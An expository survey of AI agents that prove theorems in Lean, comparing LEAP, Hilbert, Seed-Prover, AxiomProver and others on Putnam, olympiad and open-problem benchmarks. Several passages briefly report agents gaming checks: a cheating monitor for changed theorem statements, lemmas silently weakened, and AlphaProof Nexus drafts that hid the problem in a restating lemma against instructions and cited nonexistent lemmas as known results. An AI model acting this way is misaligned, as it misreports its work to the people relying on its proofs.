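5. If a lemma still resists, the agent splits it into smaller lemmas in the same way.

Kung, Song and colleagues at Google describe an agent of this kind in *LEAP* and print some of its sketches. One is for the theorem that, for any infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, … with c₀ nonzero, there is some k for which the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots.

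LEAP's sketch sets K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and chooses k to be K + 1 or 2, whichever is larger. It then assumes that the theorem fails for this k and uses four lemmas:

- The polynomial has degree k and exactly k distinct real roots.
- If k is at least 2, any such polynomial has k ≤ K.
- The chosen k is at least 2.
- The chosen k is greater than K.

The lemmas contradict each other, so the assumption was false and the theorem holds. Given the lemmas, this step takes only a few lines of Lean.

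Nearly all the difficulty is in proving k ≤ K. The idea is to divide c₀ by each root and square the results. These k positive numbers add up to K, and their product is a positive integer, so at least 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM), their average is at least 1, so K is at least k. LEAP planned seven further lemmas for this step, including AM-GM and several identities about sums and products of roots.

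### Ten lemmas with even odds

Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and a model has a 50% chance of proving each one correctly, independently of the others. A single draft gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Now suppose that Lean checks each lemma separately, and the agent keeps every proof that passes and makes up to r tries at each lemma. A lemma fails all its tries with probability (1/2)ʳ, so the chance of completing the whole proof is

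$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^r\right)^{10}.$$

The table compares this with writing r complete drafts, which takes at least as much writing.

| r | At least one of r complete drafts is correct | All ten lemmas succeed within r tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 52% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 96% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99% |

The agent will rarely need all its tries. Each lemma takes two tries on average, so all ten take about 20. Redrafting the whole proof until every lemma is correct would take 1,024 drafts on average, or 10,240 lemma proofs.

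Real lemmas vary in difficulty. If one of the ten has only a 1% chance per try, ten tries at each lemma complete the proof less than 10% of the time. If the agent can split that lemma into five that each have a 50% chance per try, the chance of completing the proof goes back up to about 99%. A false lemma is worse, because no number of tries will prove it and the agent has to change the plan. Error messages can make a second try more likely to succeed than the first.

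### LEAP's algorithm

LEAP uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments, and no model trained specially for Lean. It records its progress in a graph of goals, which are statements to prove, and decompositions, which are Lean sketches that prove a goal from a list of lemmas. Each lemma is a new goal.

A goal may have several decompositions, and any one of them is enough, but a decomposition works only if all its lemmas have proofs. Computer scientists call this an AND-OR graph. For a goal G,

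$$\text{proved}(G)\iff \text{direct}(G)\ \text{ or }\ \exists D\ \forall L\in D:\ \text{proved}(L),$$

where direct(G) means that the agent has proved G without new lemmas, D ranges over the decompositions of G, and L over the lemmas in D. The search runs as follows:

1. Enter the theorem as the first goal.
2. Take an open goal and collect its statement, its dependencies and related lemmas from the graph.
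3. Try to prove the goal directly. The model writes a proof in prose, translates it into Lean, and revises it using error messages and a search of Mathlib.
4. If that fails, write a blueprint, which is a prose plan that proposes lemmas, and translate it into a Lean sketch. Only the proposed lemmas may contain `sorry`.
5. Have Lean check the sketch, and have a model review the lemmas. The reviewer considers whether they are relevant, easier than the goal, and likely to lead to a complete proof.
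6. Check that the new lemmas would not create a circle of dependencies, and add the decomposition to the graph.
7. Continue with the new lemmas, going deeper before trying alternatives. If a branch looks unpromising, go back and try a different decomposition.

The check for circles prevents the agent from proving one lemma from a second and the second from the first. The graph stores each lemma once, so the agent can reuse a lemma proved in one branch in all the others, even if it has abandoned the plan that first needed the lemma. Blueprints can include lemmas that the current sketch doesn't use but a later step might.

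Lean can check that a goal follows from the proposed lemmas, but not whether they make the problem easier, so a lemma that merely restates the goal would pass. This happened when Kung and colleagues removed the reviewer and ran LEAP on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam. In one decomposition, the agent unfolded some definitions to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back to get the next. That second lemma was identical to the goal two levels above, and the agent repeated this loop until its budget ran out.

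LEAP failed on A5 in all eight runs without the reviewer, but solved it within two runs with the reviewer. The test covered only one problem, chosen because it was among the hardest, so it does not measure how much the reviewer helps in general. A bad review can waste effort or discard a good plan, but it cannot get a wrong proof accepted.

### How other agents divide the work

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines a general model with a smaller one trained to write Lean. The small model first gets four attempts at the theorem. If they fail, the general model searches Mathlib, writes a prose proof, and tries up to four times to write a Lean sketch. The small model then gets four attempts at each lemma in the sketch.

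Hilbert's general model checks whether a lemma is true only after the small model's attempts to prove it fail. This order saves money, because the small model is cheaper and any proof it finds also shows the lemma is true. If the lemma seems sound, the general model tries to write a proof of up to about 30 lines. If that fails too, Hilbert splits the lemma again, up to five levels deep. Unlike LEAP, Hilbert has no shared graph of lemmas, so it may work on closely related subgoals more than once.

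Some lemmas are true on paper but false in Lean. Subtraction is a common cause, since Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. A lemma can also lack an assumption that was left implicit in the prose proof.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 uses three models (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, *Seed-Prover 1.5*, 2025). One writes a prose proof, another turns it into a sketch, and the third proves the lemmas in the sketch. The system also tries to disprove lemmas, and revises the sketch if it succeeds. The third model saves each lemma that Lean accepts, so it does not have to write it out again.

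The ByteDance team trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 otherwise. During training, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. The model that writes sketches had a separate reward, given only when a sketch contained at least three lemmas and none of them were false.

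*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a set of tools and lets it choose among them rather than follow a fixed sequence of steps. It can inspect Lean's goals and errors, search for theorems, get ideas from other models, or request a prose proof. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro writes the prose proof and another checks it, for up to 20 rounds, and the proof has to pass three separate checks.

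The simplest design is AxProverBase, by Requena and colleagues, in which one model writes a proof and keeps revising it. A second model checks for cheating, such as a changed theorem statement. The first model can leave `sorry` in a draft to show which goals remain. However, AxProverBase has no separate procedure for splitting a theorem into lemmas and proving them one by one.

An agent's plan can change a great deal during a run. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes an agent's proof of a theorem of Burnside in group theory, during which the plan grew from six statements to 32. Lean accepted a proof of one early lemma, but a checking agent noticed that the lemma's statement had become weaker than the plan required. Another lemma lacked an assumption and was false as written. In both cases the agent revised the plan and continued.

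### Which parts bring the gain?

In an ablation, researchers test a component by running the agent with and without it. The table shows the clearest results. The olympiad problems come from a set that Kung and colleagues built.

| What changed | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro revises one proof up to 20 times, instead of writing 128 separate ones | 30 olympiad problems | 6 | 11 |
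| Goedel-Prover-V2 does the same | 30 olympiad problems | 3 | 2 |
| LEAP shares lemmas between branches | 60 olympiad problems | 34 | 42 |
| Hilbert splits problems, up to three levels deep | MiniF2F | 75% | 98.7% |
| Hilbert searches Mathlib | MiniF2F | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 adds prose proofs, sketches and splitting | 660 PutnamBench problems | 359 | 580 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent can request prose proofs | Putnam 2025 | 4 | 11 |
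| Numina-Lean-Agent hands a hard lemma to a separate agent | Putnam 2025 | 11 | 12 |

Some of these comparisons change more than one thing. Hilbert's 75% is the score of the small model alone with four attempts, so the improvement comes from adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as from splitting. Seed-Prover 1.5 also had a larger computing budget with the full procedure than without it.

Requena and colleagues started with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems, then added one component of an agent at a time. Letting the model revise its last proof after reading the errors brought the largest gain. Memory of earlier attempts helped second most, because without it the model tended to repeat old mistakes, and search tools came third.

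The agent proved 7% more theorems, at 20% lower total cost, when its memory consisted of short notes the model wrote for itself instead of a record of its last five attempts. A full record soon becomes long, and models handle long inputs less well.

Revision also seems to work for prose proofs, though the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues compared revising a prose proof with writing new ones on problem B4 of the 2025 Putnam. Numina-Lean-Agent completed the Lean proof after five rounds of revision, but not after ten independent prose proofs.

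Feedback helps only a model that can act on it. In the olympiad test, the Lean-trained Goedel-Prover-V2 gained nothing from up to 20 revisions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly doubled its score. Kung and colleagues attribute this difference to general skills such as interpreting errors and keeping track of a long task. Training for Lean does not rule out those skills, since Seed-Prover 1.5's trained agent solved more than half of PutnamBench without the prose and sketching models.

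The choice of general model can matter more than any other design choice. Hilbert solved 462 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its general model, but 88 with the weaker open model gpt-oss-120b. That is about as many as its small Lean model had solved without Hilbert.

AxProverBase showed a similar effect. The Claude and Gemini models did about equally badly in single attempts, but inside the agent the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems. This was partly because the Gemini models kept trying to import parts of Mathlib that were out of date or did not exist. Bad imports made up 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

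### The 2025 Putnam

The 6 December 2025 contest is the cleanest available comparison because its problems were new. Kung and colleagues ran LEAP and the first four systems in the table. The other results come from the systems' developers.

| System | Solved, of 12 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, complete proofs | 0 | 128 attempts per problem |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, complete proofs | 0 | 128 attempts per problem |
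| Hilbert with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | Two runs of up to seven days each |
| Aristotle, from the company Harmonic | 9 | Two runs |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | Nine hours |
| AxiomProver | 12 | Eight during the exam, four in the following days |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | About $50 for most problems |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | Two runs |
| MerLean-Prover with Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 789 minutes in total |

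Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in three rows, with scores of 0, 4 and 12. This is the best evidence that the way an agent organizes its work matters as well as the model it uses, although the three systems had unequal computing budgets. LEAP and MerLean-Prover ran in 2026, when written solutions were already public, so memorized solutions could have helped them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro could have learned the same solutions and still proved nothing in single attempts.

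Memorized solutions are easiest to rule out for AxiomProver, because the start-up Axiom Math received the Putnam exam problems from an official proctor as each session began. According to the company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the system had solved eight problems by the end of the exam and solved the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) over the following days.

The 12 proofs in Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* range from 340 lines, for B3, to 2,054 lines, for A5. Together they have 11,861 lines and 446 theorems, or about 37 theorems per problem. If a model had a 90% chance of proving each of 37 theorems correctly, it would get them all right in a single draft only 2% of the time.

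Problem A5 shows why these proofs are long. It asks which patterns of rises and falls fit the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n. The answer is the patterns that alternate between rise and fall. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver both thought of cutting an ordering at its largest or smallest number and treating the two sides separately. A person can sketch this argument in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver had to spell out every special case in Lean.

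Less is public about AxiomProver's design. Axiom Math describes it as an autonomous ensemble of agents. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) adds that users give it a problem in prose and it writes the Lean statement itself. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026), three of its developers, mention that it used tools to check proofs and extract theorems in the Putnam run. None of these sources shows which component lets it prove problems that single attempts miss.

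Running times are a poor basis for ranking the systems with full scores. Kung and colleagues give totals of 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, but the systems used different models and hardware. AxiomProver's times are also hard to interpret because Axiom Math lists 270 minutes for B1 and 354 for B5, yet counts both as solved during the exam, where each session lasts three hours. The figures therefore cannot be elapsed time since the problems arrived. They may be totals across parallel work or come from other runs.

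### Did people steer Numina-Lean-Agent?

Liu and colleagues reported a budget of about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. They also described a special method for A5, in which a separate agent worked on the key lemma. When they announced the result on a forum for Lean users, Joseph Myers asked who had chosen these settings and when.

Myers distinguished between developers finalizing the whole system before the exam, choosing settings after seeing the problems but running the system only once, and adjusting the settings after watching earlier attempts fail. He regarded only the first as a genuine AI solution, and the last as closer to a collaboration between people and AI.

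Liu (2026) replied in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that the team calculated the budgets after the proofs were finished. He added that no human took part in the proof of A5, and that the agent itself decided to move the lemma into a new file.

The paper, however, describes several earlier experiments in which the model got stuck on this lemma. The team suspected that the input had become too long, so they adopted the separate agent. Even if nobody intervened during the successful run, people seem to have changed the method after seeing it fail. The safest reading is that Numina-Lean-Agent solved 11 problems with its general method and the twelfth with a method developed for that problem.

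### How much can 12 problems show?

Twelve problems are enough to show that the agents outperform single attempts, but not to rank the best agents. LEAP and Aristotle differed on three problems, and LEAP solved all three. If the two systems were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, and LEAP would still solve all three one time in eight. The same calculation for LEAP and single attempts with the same model gives one in 4,096.

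Repeated runs of a single system also differ. Aristotle solved nine problems in the runs by Kung and colleagues and ten in the results that Liu and colleagues cite. It solved B4 only in the first set, and B5 and B6 only in the second.

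## How do provers fare on problems harder than the Putnam's?

Provers solve nearly all high-school contest problems and all of PutnamBench, but they score lower on olympiad problems, graduate exams and research mathematics. On open problems chosen for their importance, the best score in a controlled test is 3%. That figure measures something different from the others, because nobody had proofs for those problems when the test began, and some of the statements turned out to be false.

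The table lists problem sets roughly from easier to harder, with a leading result on each. PutnamBench would come after the first row.

| Problem set | Type of problem | Solved | Prover | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | School contests | 99.2% of 244 | Hilbert | Agent that can search Mathlib |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, basic half | Easier olympiad problems | 25 of 30 | LEAP | Formal statements only |
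| Lean-IMO-Bench, advanced half | Harder olympiad problems | 17 of 30 | LEAP | Formal statements only |
| FormalQualBench | PhD qualifying exams | 10 of 23 | MerLean-Prover | 4 hours (one proof took longer) |
| AnnalsChallenge | Published research theorems | 40 of 50 | AxiomProver | No common limit |
| OEIS Open | Mostly neglected open conjectures | 147 of 492 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 |
| Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures | Open problems of mixed difficulty | 9 of 353 | AlphaProof Nexus | 3,000 working sessions |
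| FrontierMath Erdős | Open problems chosen for importance | 2 of 68 | GPT-6 Astra | $300 and 72 hours |

### From school contests to graduate exams

Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu published miniF2F in 2022. Many of its problems come from American school contests and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Hilbert solves all but two of the 244 test problems, so the set can no longer separate the best provers.

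Olympiad problems need little theory, but a solution can require an unusual idea and many steps. *LEAP* introduced Lean-IMO-Bench to test provers on these problems. Lean experts wrote and checked its 60 statements by hand, including 14 in geometry, a subject PutnamBench covers little. The LEAP agent, which splits theorems into lemmas, solved 83.3% of the basic half and 56.7% of the advanced half. Its overall rate was 70%, compared with 48% for Aristotle and 5% for models trained specially to write Lean.

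Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside LEAP, attempted a complete proof of each problem 128 times, but solved only six of the 30 problems in the basic half and one in the advanced half. On the basic half, 4.6% of its attempts succeeded.

ProofBench covers advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, including analysis, algebra, probability, number theory and logic. The company Vals AI made it with Lean experts, who vetted a formal statement for each problem. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the leaderboard uses 100 private problems and gives each model up to 40 turns, with tools for searching Mathlib and running code. Because the problems are private, models are less likely to have trained on them, but outsiders cannot check the statements for errors the way provers and volunteers did for PutnamBench.

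FormalQualBench, from the company Math, Inc., has 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Li and colleagues report that MerLean-Prover solved ten of them, nine within the usual four-hour limit and the other in four hours and 40 minutes. The strongest published open-source rival, OpenGauss, solved eight, and Claude Code without additions solved four. MerLean-Prover's ten proofs averaged about two hours and $118 each, not counting the 13 failures.

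The same prover, with the same model, had solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in an average of 66 minutes. The drop to ten of 23 therefore reflects both the harder theorems and the time limit. When Li and colleagues ran MerLean-Prover eight more times on each of four solved theorems, it found a proof every time. But some proofs of the Banach–Stone theorem, a result about spaces of continuous functions, took more than four hours, and one earlier trial took 17. Those successes would have counted as failures under a strict time limit.

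Using a cheaper model did not always lower the total cost. On one theorem, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $26.24, almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7, because it divided the proof into nine statements instead of three. Haiku also did not finish two of the longer theorems in 12 hours.

Aristotle solved nine of 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in the LEAP team's runs, 48% of Lean-IMO-Bench, and six of 23 theorems in FormalQualBench. The test conditions differed and nobody has validated the FormalQualBench score, but the decline suggests that a prover's Putnam score is a poor guide to how well it will do on graduate mathematics.

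### Theorems from recent research

Anyone can propose a problem for lean-eval, the public leaderboard on Lean's website, and the organizers review each one. They look for theorems that are hard but usually not open and that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, preferably ones with a published written proof. Developers submit their own solutions, and a program called Comparator checks them. Comparator accepts a solution only if it proves the identical statement, uses no extra axioms, and passes a fresh check by Lean's kernel.

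By late November 2026, AxiomProver led the Lean leaderboard with 264 solved problems. They include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, that any set in ordinary space containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension three. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved it earlier. Another solved problem is Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional shape matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly.

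The 264 solved problems do not give a proof rate, because developers choose what to attempt and the leaderboard does not record their failures or impose a common budget. The leaderboard also puts Aristotle at a disadvantage, because the organizer usually dropped a candidate problem as too easy if Aristotle could solve it in a single query.

One subset of the leaderboard has a clear total number of problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) contains the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals, stated in Lean without proofs. The team wrote the statements by hand over ten months. They rated all 207 papers in the volumes from 2020 to mid-2026 by how hard the main theorem would be to state with Mathlib, then started with the easiest. By 2 October 2026, less than seven weeks after the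 dataset's release, AxiomProver had proved 40 of them.

| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Stated in Lean | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (definitions already in Mathlib) | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (definitions would take a major project) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

The 80% score applies only to theorems that were relatively easy to state. Measured against all 207 papers, the 40 proofs would give a score of 19%. Coverage also varies by subject. Eight of the 13 combinatorics papers have statements, but none of the 16 papers on topological and Lie groups do.

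Some theorems are easy to state but very hard to prove. Several statements from group theory use only elementary terms, but their published proofs rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose own proof fills more than ten thousand pages and has not been fully formalized. This may help explain why eight theorems at the easiest level remained unproved while all 11 at the next level had proofs.

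The next two systems, Humanifa (spelled Humanfia among the PutnamBench scores) and NEAR AI's agent, had proved 34 and 33 of the theorems. Both had full scores on PutnamBench, so the Annals set can still distinguish between provers that tie there. Browning and colleagues warn that developers differed in budget, number of attempts, human help and access to the original papers. The ranking may therefore reflect these differences as well as the provers' ability.

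All these theorems already had written proofs. A prover with access to the paper could concentrate on translating the argument and building whatever Mathlib lacked. For an open problem, a prover must also find the argument.

### The first large searches on open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some obscure and some famous. Volunteers and Google DeepMind staff have stated many of them in Lean in a library called Formal Conjectures. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the library. The agent had up to 3,000 episodes per statement, each a session in which a model edits a draft proof and reads Lean's errors. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each.

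One of the nine, problem 125, concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether, for all large n, these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the integers up to n. The formal statement left the answer open, so the agent had to choose it. It proved that the answer is no, using the fact that powers of 3 and powers of 4 are sometimes nearly equal.

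The nine statements belong to only seven numbered problems, so nine of 353 is a rate for formal statements rather than for Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. The result on another depended on the meaning of "density", and two remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

A simpler version of AlphaProof Nexus, in which models only wrote proofs and read Lean's errors, later solved the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest. LEAP also solved all nine, so the full version's elaborate design was not necessary for them. But Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the simpler version only on problems the full one had already solved, so they could not have found any that only the simpler version can solve.

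In the most promising drafts for a sample of the failures, the agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when its instructions forbade this. Other drafts relied on nonexistent lemmas that the agent described as known results.

The DeepMind team's second search covered 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini selected the conjectures and translated them into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal sequence began with the right numbers. The agent proved 44 of the conjectures, or 9%.

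A few months later, other models did much better on the same conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran general language models in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 conjectures (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture.

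Adamczewski takes this as support for simple agents over elaborate ones. But the comparison also reflects progress in the models, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus. The count of 147 is also less reliable than DeepMind's 44, because people reviewed all 44 of DeepMind's solved statements and nobody did the same for the 147. Some of the 147 may be easy only because they were translated incorrectly. When Adamczewski rechecked all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with a second program, the total came to 144.

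Success rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending and had not clearly leveled off by $200. The same nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale appears when a benchmark's problems range widely in difficulty. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

The OEIS scores show that models can settle many open questions cheaply, but most of these questions had probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the database lists no links or references on the sequence.

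### Successes without a denominator

Most reports of AI solving open problems do not come from searches like these. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint, in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that "successes are announced and failures are not." If an AI system is reported to have solved ten problems, a reader therefore cannot tell whether it tried ten or a thousand. Tao also objected that announcements often omit the cost and the amount of human guidance, and that it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

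When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, it put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not mention how many other problems had used up $2,000 without a solution. Epoch AI made a similar complaint in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, that AI companies had produced the most impressive results but disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

With a fixed list of problems, readers can see how many a prover attempted as well as how many it solved. Evaluators choose the problems before any model attempts them, then report every result, including the failures. If they also fix the budget and allow no human help, readers can compare models and estimate what a solution costs. The number of problems attempted was already known for DeepMind's searches, but the Erdős statements were whichever ones people had formalized, including many parts and variants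 of the same problem.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős from 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution, if a person found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The result was 68 formal conjectures. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures, and Epoch AI produced the other 18 by machine translation, which Bloom reviewed. He acknowledges that the choice reflects his taste. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea could conceivably settle several of them.

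Each model had one attempt to prove each conjecture or its negation, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

The score would have been three without a correction for cost. The evaluators first estimated costs using an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. They then discarded Astra's disproof of problem 1, posed in 1931, because it had actually cost $405.

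A gap of two problems is weak evidence by itself, because a model with a 3% chance of resolving each problem would still score zero out of 68 about one time in eight. The repeated attempts are much stronger evidence of Astra's lead. Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300, while the other four models each failed on both.

With the extra attempts, some on larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68 problems. It resolved two of those five in only one of three attempts. Another 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced no solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000, based on the benchmark run, where a $300 attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions, so the extra attempts found more solutions but at a higher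 cost per solution.

### What a low rate means when no proof is known

PutnamBench's statements are all meant to be true, and their written solutions are public. An open conjecture may be false, and then any attempt to prove it will fail.

The conjecture in Problem 74 was false. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colors needed to give joined points different colors. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which any n points need only two colors after a few lines are deleted. They suspected that such a graph could have an infinite chromatic number, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with n. Astra proved that three colors always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

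The list includes conjectures that cannot all be true. One problem asks for the fewest colors that can cover the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. A prover can therefore succeed by ruling out a value as well as by proving the right one.

A model can fail on a problem for several reasons. It may not have found an argument, or it may have found one but been unable to write it in Lean, perhaps because Mathlib lacks standard results that the argument uses. It may have shown that the conjecture would imply another famous open problem, which mathematicians would value but the benchmark does not count. The statement could also, in principle, be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. A score of 3% does not distinguish between these causes, so it is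 not a measure of skill in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra did much better on research problems that it could answer in ordinary prose. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave it ten problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Expert reviewers judged seven of its answers correct. Because these problems had short solutions and also required no Lean, comparing this result with Astra's 3% cannot show which difference mattered more.

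In their survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores and solutions to open problems are different kinds of achievement, not steps on one scale. The results on the Annals theorems and the Erdős problems support this view, since a prover could do well on the Annals theorems by translating known arguments and still fail to produce new ones for the Erdős problems.

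Low rates on open problems can also go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The 17 include 15 of the 66 problems that Astra had not resolved within the $300 limit. Later models may learn the published solutions in training, so Epoch AI suggests comparing those models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

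## Is a low rate a failure of mathematics or of translation into Lean?

Models that write a whole proof in one go can often solve a problem in prose but cannot express the solution in Lean. Researchers who tested models in both forms found far more correct proofs in prose, and many failed Lean proofs directly followed a correct written argument. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of prose, because readers accept missing steps that Lean rejects. On the hardest problems, the mathematics often fails too. Agents have since closed the gap between prose and Lean on Putnam problems, but not in olympiad geometry.

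### Putnam problems in prose

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 written proofs by six language models for *The Open Proof Corpus* and had 13 people grade them. All the graders had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. They saw the problem, the proof and, where available, an official solution, but not the model's name. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90% of them.

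For the comparison with Lean, the corpus includes 114 problems from PutnamBench. When a problem asked for an answer, the models were given the answer along with the problem, as provers usually are. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct proof for almost 83% of the problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, then the best open model for writing Lean, proved under 19% in Lean.

Goedel-Prover-V2's 19% covers only the 114 problems in the subset used by Dekoninck and colleagues, who obtained the model's result on each problem from its developers. On the whole of PutnamBench, which had 657 problems at around that time, the model solved 86, or 13%. A rate just under 19% on the subset means 21 problems. If those 21 are among the 86, the model solved 65 of the other 543, or 12%, so the subset was probably easier than the benchmark as a whole. Gemini's 83% may therefore be a little too high as an estimate for all of PutnamBench.

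The comparison changes the model as well as the language, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general model and Goedel-Prover-V2 specializes in Lean. Using a general model for both would probably have widened the gap, because the Claude and Gemini models that Requena and colleagues tested without feedback proved only about 5% of their PutnamBench sample. The number of attempts also favored Lean, as Goedel-Prover-V2 had 184 per problem, while Gemini's score is for single proofs.

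The graders' standard was also looser than Lean's. A written proof passed if it would earn at least five of seven points in a competition. Graders could forgive a small calculation error, an overlooked easy case, or a skipped step that needed little reasoning. They had to reject a proof that called a difficult step trivial, left out long algebra, extended a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem too obscure to find online. Lean would reject a proof with any of the forgiven flaws, so some of Gemini's passing proofs would need small repairs before anyone could translate them.

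### What if the model already has a proof?

*LEAP* reports results for three tasks on the olympiad problems of Lean-IMO-Bench: writing a proof in prose, proving the Lean statement, and translating a correct written proof into Lean.

| Task | Model | Basic half | Advanced half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof in prose | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Prove the Lean statement | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average over 128 attempts | 4.6% | 0.2% |
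| Translate a correct written proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro, average over 128 attempts | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The prose scores are for an older version of Gemini, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. They also seem to use a different scale. 55.2% and 17.6% don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, but they match 116 and 37 points out of 210, or seven points per problem. Partly correct written proofs apparently earned partial credit, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof.

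The translation task avoids both difficulties because it uses the same model and scoring as the second task but supplies a written proof, so the model does not have to find an argument. The written proof changed neither the average on the basic half nor the number of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, which stayed at six basic and one advanced.

The small rise on the advanced half, from 0.2% to 0.8%, must therefore come from a single problem in each condition. If it was the same problem, Gemini's success rate on it rose from about 6% to about 24% per attempt. A written proof can evidently help with a problem the model can already sometimes prove in Lean, but Gemini still proved none of the other 29.

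*LEAP* concludes that mathematical reasoning is not the bottleneck, because the model can already solve these problems in prose. The translation results support this for the basic half. But on the advanced half, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned less than a fifth of the points in prose, so most of those problems were too hard for it even without Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro may do better in prose, but the comparison doesn't include a score for it.

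### The same model in both languages

Two other studies compare prose and Lean within a single model. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 problems in abstract algebra, 100 at the level of honors or graduate courses (FATE-H) and 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond (FATE-X). Most models wrote a proof in prose before attempting the Lean version, even when not told to, so PhDs and postdocs in algebra graded the prose in one response per problem and ignored the Lean code.

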